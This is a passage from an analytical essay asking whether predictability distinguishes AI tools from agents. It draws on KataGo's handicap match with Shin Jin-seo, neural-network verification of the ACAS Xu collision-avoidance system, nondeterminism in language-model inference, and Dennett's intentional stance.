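*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined transformer layers with the older kind and cut an adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. A new attacker trained against this network might do better, as happened with the other defences. KataGo gained a transformer network in summer 2026, which makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But since the vision transformer had the same weakness, the new design alone may not remove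 it.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

Forecasts of KataGo's results can also fail when the opponent plays ordinary, good Go. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, whereas Shin had five hours per game. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, Shin settled large areas of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. Shin won the third by 11.5 points, again largely by avoiding fights.

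*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported that most experts had expected KataGo to win the match and thought that even one win for Shin would be a success. But it also put Shin's chance of winning at 99 per cent at the start of the deciding game, because of the handicap. That figure was probably based on both sides playing like a strong engine, while the experts expected a human to make mistakes and lose the lead. The two forecasts concerned the same engine and differed mainly in their assumptions about Shin, which nobody could have learned from KataGo's rules.

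## An aircraft collision-avoidance controller: proving limits on behaviour

Anyone could download KataGo, but its users did not know which positions it would misplay. Engineers can sometimes prove that a smaller network will not make a certain mistake on any input in a stated range. Researchers have often tested methods for finding such proofs on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

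### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven pieces of information about its own aircraft, the "ownship", and the other one, the "intruder". Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list them as follows:

- the distance between the aircraft
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
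- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

Every second, the system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no turn. The other four are for a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, to the left or right.

The system began as a table that scored each advisory in each situation. Its designers computed the scores with dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The first table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping entries where the scores changed little made it 180 times smaller, but it still held five scores for each of 120 million situations. At four bytes per score, it took up 2.4 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

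Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. The network's best-scoring advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of the table's situations. Running it also took 50 times as long as looking up the table, so they replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Only one of these runs in each situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks allowed about 145 near-collisions per million and the table about 147.

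A machine that uses a table like this is clearly following predefined rules, but the scores in the table come from planning. The designers calculated beforehand what might follow each advisory, so the aircraft does not have to plan in flight.

Anyone with the table or the weights can replay the system's response to a recorded encounter, but they cannot list a flight's advisories in advance because those depend on what the intruder does. Engineers mainly want to know whether any situation would produce a dangerous advisory. They could check the table entry by entry, but the networks have no finite list of inputs to check because their inputs vary continuously.

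### A proof for two units

The networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or 0 if it is not. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Two such units are enough to reproduce the doubling rule that Lorenz used to illustrate the growth of errors:

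u = max(0, x)

v = max(0, x − ½)

y = 2u − 4v

Suppose we want to prove that the output y is between 0 and 1 whenever the input x is. We could start by working out the range of each unit. Here u is between 0 and 1 and v is between 0 and ½, so y must be between −2 and 2. This bound is true but too loose, because it ignores that u and v both depend on x.

To do better, we divide the problem into cases in which every unit is linear. The first unit needs only one case, since x is never negative and u therefore always equals x. The second unit has two:

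1. If x is at most ½, then v = 0 and y = 2x, which rises from 0 to 1.
2. If x is at least ½, then v = x − ½ and y = 2x − 4(x − ½) = 2 − 2x, which falls from 1 to 0.

The output stays between 0 and 1 in both cases, so we have proved the property for infinitely many inputs. But the proof depends on the range of inputs we chose. If we allow inputs up to 1.1, the property fails, because 1.1 gives an output of −0.2.

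The proof also covers repeated use of the rule, because every output is an allowed next input. The rule is chaotic, so we cannot forecast its hundredth value from an approximate starting value, but we know that every value will stay in the range from 0 to 1.

### What Reluplex proved

Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be as many as 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. That is too many to check one by one, even though each case is easy to check.

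Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of the splitting. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property:

1. It treats the number going into each ReLU and the number coming out as separate unknowns. It then uses the simplex method, a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities, to find values that satisfy everything except the ReLUs.
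2. It corrects the ReLUs whose two numbers do not match.
3. As it goes, it narrows the range of each unknown. If a ReLU's input can no longer change sign, only one case is left for it.
4. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if it has already had to correct that ReLU several times.

If all the numbers match, Reluplex has found a counterexample. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, it has proved the property. Reluplex often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs to settle the rest.

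Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all 45. These are six of them, with the total time for the checks that finished:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
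| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

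Across all ten properties, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and left 5 checks unfinished. The researchers judged 35 of the counterexamples to be acceptable behaviour, so in these cases the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate another turn above "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. The last counterexample showed a real mismatch between a network and the table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining.

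Reluplex also allowed a limited kind of prediction. Katz and colleagues chose five inputs and asked whether small changes to them could alter the advisory. For three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that no change up to the largest size tested could do so. Someone who knew one of those three inputs only to within that margin could therefore still predict the advisory with certainty.

### How hard verification can get

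Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the solution is an input that violates the property, and we can check it by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

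The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and ask whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. The translation works like this:

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C.
2. For a clause with values p, q and r, use a ReLU to calculate 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)). This is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
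3. Add up the results for all n clauses. The total is n only if every clause is true.

A method that always decided quickly whether such a network can output n could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. (The full proof adds units that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Most computer scientists doubt that any method can solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

This is a much weaker obstacle than Rice's theorem, which rules out a general checker for what programs do, even with unlimited time. A ReLU network has finitely many cases to check, so a checker with enough time will always reach an answer. A result about the hardest networks also may not apply to the ones engineers build.

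### From one advisory to a whole flight

The third property in the table is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested it for distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The gap then closes by at least 1,940 feet every second, so the aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, so the networks' advisory is sensible but comes too late to matter.

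A proof that a flight is safe has to include the aircraft's motion, because ACAS Xu works in a closed loop. Each advisory changes the ownship's heading, and therefore the next inputs, and also determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

Reachability analysis is one way to check a closed loop. We take the set of all possible starting states, calculate every state the system could be in one step later, and repeat. If none of these sets contains a collision, the system is safe for the period we covered. The exact sets often have complicated shapes, so many programs replace them with simpler, slightly larger ones. If the larger sets contain no collision, neither do the exact ones, but if they do contain one, we don't know whether it can happen.

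### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They asked how the aircraft could have reached those positions.

They made the problem easier for the system than real flying is. The intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the ownship followed each advisory immediately and exactly. They checked for collisions once a second.

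Bak and Tran also gave the controller a third form. Before each run of a network, they rounded positions to the nearest point on a 500-foot grid, speeds to the nearest 100 feet per second, and headings to the nearest 1.5 degrees. The networks then received only a finite number of inputs, so the controller again behaved like a large table, and they could use replay to check a property for all of those inputs.

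The search had four steps:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the vertical gap had been closing.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have issued the advisory that led to the near-collision.
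4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete encounter that starts outside the system's range and ends in a near-collision. The search found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and these also ended in near-collisions.

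In one encounter, a slow ownship started turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

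They then looked for conditions in which the controller was safe. With finer rounding and ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the rounded controller avoids every near-collision under their assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million groups and took 32 minutes on a large server. It did not extend to the original networks, for which the search also found a near-collision at an ownship speed of 964 feet per second.

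Random simulation would probably have missed this last case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the vertical gap was closing. In the few that ended in a near-collision, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second. A controller can also do well on average in simulations and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as this one did when it turned the ownship back into the intruder's path.

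### Verification in 2026

The questions that took Reluplex days now take less than two minutes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the competition, including the five that Reluplex did not finish, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

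The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Bak and a colleague created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Some of the networks were far larger than those of ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although these concerned only small changes to particular pictures. Size is not the only difficulty. For three traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters each, no program proved any of the 45 properties, and the best program found counterexamples to 36.

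Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, because certification authorities require strong evidence before they approve such software. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within a set range when the sensor readings are within certain ranges. Seven programs settled all 62 of the company's questions.

The checking programs can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. To catch these errors, the organisers include networks built from 3-SAT problems with known answers, much like the networks in the proof of NP-completeness. Rounding causes another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but the network runs on a computer that rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces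 of code for testing programs that check the software as it actually runs.

Closed loops are harder, and a separate annual competition for control systems with neural networks attracted only four programs in 2026. But there is a way to turn a claim about an unlimited future into a claim about a single step. It uses a Lyapunov function, which has the same namesake as the Lyapunov exponent but is a different idea. The function, V, gives each state a number that is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else. Suppose we can prove that

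V(next state) < V(present state)

for every state other than rest in which V is below some limit c. V can then never rise to c, so the system stays in that region forever, and under mild conditions it settles towards rest. The proof for Lorenz's rule also relied on checking one step, but it showed only that the value stays in its range, not that it settles.

Ladner and colleagues include 80 questions of this kind about a simulated four-rotor drone. Two programs settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other program proved any. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also reports a new technique that can more than halve the time α,β-CROWN needs to check neural Lyapunov functions. However, the drone's motion in the 2026 test comes from another neural network, trained to imitate the physics.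 The proofs therefore guarantee stability only for that imitation, and a real drone might behave differently.

### "Verifiable" instead of "predictable"

A defender of the predictability test might now revise it to say that a system is a tool if we can prove that it has a stated property throughout its operating domain, the range of conditions it is meant for. Bak and Tran took the ACAS Xu prototype's operating domain to be distances up to 60,760 feet, with speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft carrying the system and up to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder.

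The advantages of this version are that nobody has to foresee the inputs and that it makes clear what we are predicting. The pedestrian crossing passes easily if the property is that cars and pedestrians never get a green light at the same time. The UK Ministry of Defence seems to have had something similar in mind when it called the Phalanx gun automated because it works within very limited parameters.

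But the classification depends on which property we choose. We can prove that ACAS Xu always issues one of five advisories, but the same would be true of a human pilot with five buttons. The prototype fails on the property that matters most, avoiding collisions. The rounded controller passes when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster, but fails somewhere between 950 and 1,000. The new test would therefore classify the same controller as a tool in a fast aircraft and as an agent in a slightly slower one, when it seems more sensible to call it a tool with a fault.

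The result also depends on the model of the surroundings. Bak and Tran's proof assumes that the intruder flies straight. If the intruder were faster than the ownship and trying to hit it, no controller could guarantee safety, so none would count as a tool.

Verifiability also depends on more than what a system does. One set of networks in the 2026 competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. A checker with limited time might verify the original but not the rewritten version. Asking what is verifiable with unlimited time would avoid this problem, but then we could settle any such question about the output of any ReLU network, including one that plans or pursues goals.

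Passing the test would therefore mostly show that engineers had designed a system carefully and limited the conditions in which it works. They can do this for an agent too. Suppose a human pilot flies a drone by remote control, and a small onboard program replaces any command that would take the drone out of a region that engineers have proved safe. The drone and its pilot together have a verified limit on their behaviour, but the pilot is still an agent, free to fly anywhere inside the region.

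## A language model with frozen weights

The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers and return one of five advisories. A language model is also a neural network with fixed weights, but its input is text, which can be about anything and run to hundreds of pages, so it is a clear example of a frozen policy with open-ended inputs. Some people call language models tools partly because their rules are fixed, while others use the same models to build agents.

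### From text to the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model chooses from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the calculation with an invented customer-service model that has only four tokens to choose from. Given the text "refund order please", the weights produce a score z for each token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

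p(token) = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

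None of the steps so far are random. The software then picks a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.637 selects the token for looking up the order, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects the token for escalating the case, and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Developers choose this randomness and can remove it or make it repeatable, so replay prediction works in principle. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. To keep the randomness but make it repeatable, developers can reuse a seed, because the algorithm that generates the "random" numbers gives the same series whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal include a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and checks that both produce the same text from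 the same seed.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

Companies that run language models for many users often cannot reproduce an answer, even at temperature zero. Horace He and colleagues explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They ran the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all the completions agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 had one word and 8 had another, and the most common full completion appeared only 78 times.

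The explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Many people had assumed that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. But the researchers found that most operations in a language model give exactly the same result when repeated on the same data. The differences arise in another way:

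1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server.
3. To save time, the software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions.
4. The scores change very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one can come out on top.
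5. That token becomes part of the text, so everything after it can change too.

A passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the post adds that this happens on ordinary processors as well as on graphics chips.

The server is therefore deterministic if we count everyone's requests as its input, but it looks random to a single user, who cannot see other people's requests. The UK definition of an automated system similarly mentioned the rules but left out the inputs.

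The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting the main operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In one test, the fix increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but only one in deterministic mode. vLLM, a popular program for running models, now offers the fix as a single setting (*Batch Invariance*).

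Most operators don't turn on the fix that makes output repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggests that this may be why people mainly use the fix for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) describes an alternative that processes 15 to 324 per cent more text in the same time.

Factors other than batching can interfere with replay. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied requests sent one at a time, where reusing stored calculations from the start of a text changes how many tokens the model processes at once. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the answer. An exact copy of the system therefore has to reproduce these conditions as well as the weights.

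None of this seems to bear on agency. The fix doesn't change the weights, the prompt or any goal in the prompt. If unrepeatable answers made a model an agent, an operator could turn the agent into a tool by changing one setting. The 80 completions differed because other people's requests changed how the server rounded its sums, and it is hard to see how that would make the model more of an agent. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* disagrees, proposing that irrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for "agentive artificial intelligence".

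### Running Rule 110 on a language model

Even when a model's arithmetic is repeatable, running it may be the quickest way to find out what it will write. A model reads its own output, so it can use the text as memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a model used this way can carry out any computation a computer can. In the paper's setup, the model reads a few tokens at the start of a string and adds new ones at the end. The software then removes the first token, and the model reads again.

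A small invented example shows how this can run Rule 110, the cellular automaton from the section on open source code. The model reads three tokens and appends the new value of the middle one. The symbol # marks the start of a row and counts as 0 for its neighbours.

```
# 0 1 1       reads # 0 1, adds # 1
0 1 1 # 1     reads 0 1 1, adds 1
1 1 # 1 1     reads 1 1 #, adds 1
1 # 1 1 1     reads 1 # 1, adds nothing
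# 1 1 1
```

The row 011 has become 111, as Rule 110 requires. To produce as many rows as we like, the model only has to add the correct continuation for each of 20 possible combinations of three tokens.

Schuurmans and colleagues proved that 2,027 rules of this general kind are enough to run any program. They also found a prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly at temperature zero. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Qiu and colleagues proved that there is a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

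So a shortcut that worked for every prompt would also work for every program. By the halting theorem, no general method can even tell whether such a system will stop. But these results assume unlimited text, and Gemini can read only a limited amount at once, so other software has to store the rest. The system must also apply its rules correctly every time, which requires repeatable arithmetic that servers usually lack.

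A model without outside storage has finite memory, so at temperature zero, with repeatable arithmetic, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself. But if it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can read a million tokens at once, the number of possible texts has about 4.7 million digits, so waiting for it to stop or repeat could take far too long.

Being able to run any program does not make something an agent either. A laptop is a tool, and it can run any program within the limits of its memory.

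### What we can prove about a transformer

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether a single method could answer one of the simplest questions about any transformer: is there a text that it accepts? For a spam filter, we might ask whether any message containing certain forbidden words would get through. They studied encoders, which read a text and give one verdict without writing anything. The answer depends on the limits we assume:

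| Limits on the transformer | Can one method always answer? |
|---|---|
| None on text length or precision | No |
| Precision grows only slowly with text length | No |
| Maximum text length | Yes, but it can take extremely long |
| Fixed number of bits for every number | Yes, but it can take extremely long |

With a maximum length, we could in principle try every text, but even 20 tokens, each chosen from a list of 50,000, give about 9.5 × 10^93 texts. The last row is closest to real computers. Mathematicians have proved that no fast method can solve all the problems it includes. For the ReLU networks used in ACAS Xu, most computer scientists suspect the same but have not proved it.

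Questions of this kind can be even harder to answer for transformers that also write text. Sälzer and colleagues cite earlier proofs that some of these transformers can run any program, which makes almost every such question impossible to answer by a general method.

Like Rice's theorem, these results still allow proofs about a particular model, but it is often easier to prove something about the software around it. For example, if a shop's software rejected any refund above £50, that limit would hold whatever the model wrote, provided the model had no other way to pay customers.

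### Do models fail in a consistent way?

Someone who can neither replay a model nor prove much about it can still measure how it usually behaves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that make mistakes tend to make the same one each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Incoherence" here means variance as a share of total error.

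This share is easier to understand with an invented case. Suppose a question has one right answer, and the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it makes a mistake. If p is the fraction of attempts it gets right, then under one of the paper's measures, bias² is 2(1 − p)² and variance is 2p(1 − p).

| Right answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
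| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is the most incoherent, but we can predict its answer correctly nine times out of ten. For the model in the middle row, we'd be right only half the time. A highly incoherent model can therefore still be easy to predict. High incoherence means that when the model makes a mistake, another attempt will often fix it.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. They collected at least 30 answers to each question in tests of science and general knowledge, and ran each of 500 programming tasks 30 times. The models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but much more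 incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The larger models also got more of the hardest questions right, which can raise incoherence by itself, as the table shows. So the trend on the hardest questions is weak evidence that larger models are harder to predict.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The transformers ran at temperature zero, and the variance came from 4,096 different starting points. A system can therefore be incoherent in this sense without any randomness.

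Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This complicates the predictability test, because a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be more predictable than one whose mistakes fit no goal, yet it would also look more like an agent.

### Did more capable agents become more predictable?

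Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency and predictability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings. It tried each task five times. The temperature was zero, except for reasoning models, which don't let users set it.

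To measure whether a model gets the same result each time, they averaged this score over all the tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, so a model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. A task scores 0.36 if four attempts succeed and 0.04 if three do.

Rabanser and colleagues define predictability as how well a model's stated confidence matches its success. They divide it into calibration, which is whether the confidence is right on average, and discrimination, which is whether it helps us tell which tasks will fail. An agent that succeeds at 80 per cent of its tasks and always says it is 80 per cent confident has good calibration but no discrimination.

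The models became much more accurate over those two years, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The results were uneven:

- Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Across repeated runs, models tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models.
- Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the assistant tasks.
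- Many models still did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, though the newest ones were generally a little better.

The last result concerns advance prediction, because someone who knows roughly what a user will ask does not know the exact words.

More capable models therefore became easier to predict in some ways but not in others. They succeed more often, so a forecast of success is more often right, and their own confidence is a better guide to their success rate. But it is still hard to predict whether a given attempt will succeed or in what order the model will act. The newer models are plainly better at pursuing goals, yet if predictability separated tools from agents, they would have moved towards being tools on some of these measures and hardly moved on others.

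### The argument from determinism

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems are tools because people set their goals from outside and the systems "behave deterministically". Rehak attributes variation in ChatGPT's answers to "deliberately built-in random parameters", which developers chose.

The claim about randomness is not quite right. At temperature zero, the choice of tokens has no built-in randomness, yet the Thinking Machines researchers still got 80 different completions. The differences were a side effect of making servers faster. But Rehak is right that this kind of variation is not evidence of agency, and also rules out variation from complexity or error as evidence.

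The argument excludes too much. If deterministic behaviour means that a system is not an agent, and randomness cannot make it one, then no mixture of the two could be an agent. That might exclude humans too, since brain processes may be deterministic, random or a mixture. Rehak also limits the conclusion to the time before artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities such as abstract thought and motivation. But if such a system ran on a digital computer, it could be as deterministic as today's models, and determinism would then not be what prevents a system from being an agent.

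Rehak has other reasons that don't depend on determinism. One is that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, a conscious decision and responsibility. Another is that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies that build and use them. These may well be good reasons, but they don't establish how predictable a language model is.

### The same weights in two uses

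Suppose a shop uses a language model in two ways. In the first, an employee pastes in a customer's complaint and asks what to do. The model suggests looking up the order, and the employee decides whether to do so. In the second, a short program gives the model the goal of resolving the complaint and then repeats these steps:

1. Send the model the goal and everything that has happened so far.
2. If the model asks for a tool, such as the order database or the refund system, run it.
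3. Add the result to the text.
4. Stop when the model reports that it has finished.

The model now looks up the order, reads the result, issues a refund and writes to the customer. The weights and the function from text to probabilities are the same in both cases, but many people would call the first system a tool and the second an agent. This is close to Karnofsky's original contrast between a program that displays the best action and one that carries it out.

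Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, draws roughly the same line. A model on its own turns prompts into responses and keeps no memory between them. An agent runs such a model in a persistent loop, acts without waiting for each instruction, pursues goals and deals with an open environment. Foster says that agents generate policies while they run, but "policy" there means a plan for a particular task, and the model's mapping from text to probabilities stays fixed.

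The loop adds rules, so a defender of the test could correctly object that the two systems, taken as wholes, follow different rules. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the software around the model often determines which tools exist, what stays in the model's memory and when it stops. But these rules can be short, deterministic and public. Someone who has them and the weights knows all the rules of the second system, just as someone with the weights and the sampling software knows all the rules of the first.

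The defender might then say that the loop is harder to predict because databases and customers supply new inputs. It usually is. But we can change how predictable each system is without changing what it does:

| | Temperature zero, repeatable arithmetic, recorded surroundings | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answers one question | Same answer every time | Answer varies |
| Works in a loop with tools | Same actions every time | Actions vary |

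"Recorded surroundings" means the database and the customer respond exactly as they did before, as engineers might arrange for a test. With the settings in the first column, we can replay every action in the loop, although the system still pursues its goal. With random sampling, we cannot predict which suggestion the employee will get, but the model still only makes a suggestion. The predictability test would therefore sort these systems by column, while the usual distinction between tools and agents sorts them by row.

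Rehak would presumably call all four systems tools. Someone else might call all four agents, because even a single answer involves many steps in which the model reads its own output. This disagreement is not about predictability. Foster agrees with Rehak that the model follows fixed rules, describing it as a "fixed parameterized function", but still calls the system in the loop an agent.

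## A moving triangle in a grid: which description predicts better?

We can approach disagreements like the one between Rehak and Foster by asking which kind of description predicts a system best, rather than whether we can predict it at all. The idea comes from Dennett, and several research groups have since turned it into calculations.

### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances. With the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent,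 work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance can save a lot of calculation. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the phone repeats that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. A listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Martian physicists who tracked every particle could predict the same thing, but only by calculating every turn and stop along the way.

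For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can use the intentional stance to predict its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". An agent is then a system that we can predict once we know what it wants. This almost reverses the predictability test, under which an agent is a system that we can't predict even when we know its rules.

One worry is that the intentional stance fits everything. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. A goal-based description is useful only if it gives us predictions we couldn't get as easily without it.

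### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison precise. They describe a "device" directly by its policy. They describe an "agent" by the goal it optimises, and work out its actions from that. We can describe any system in both ways, so the question is which description works better. They discuss three examples, adapted from Dennett's stone, thermostat and game-playing computer:

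- A falling stone follows a parabola. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path, so it is easier to use Newton's laws directly.
- A thermostat is a borderline case. "Start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.
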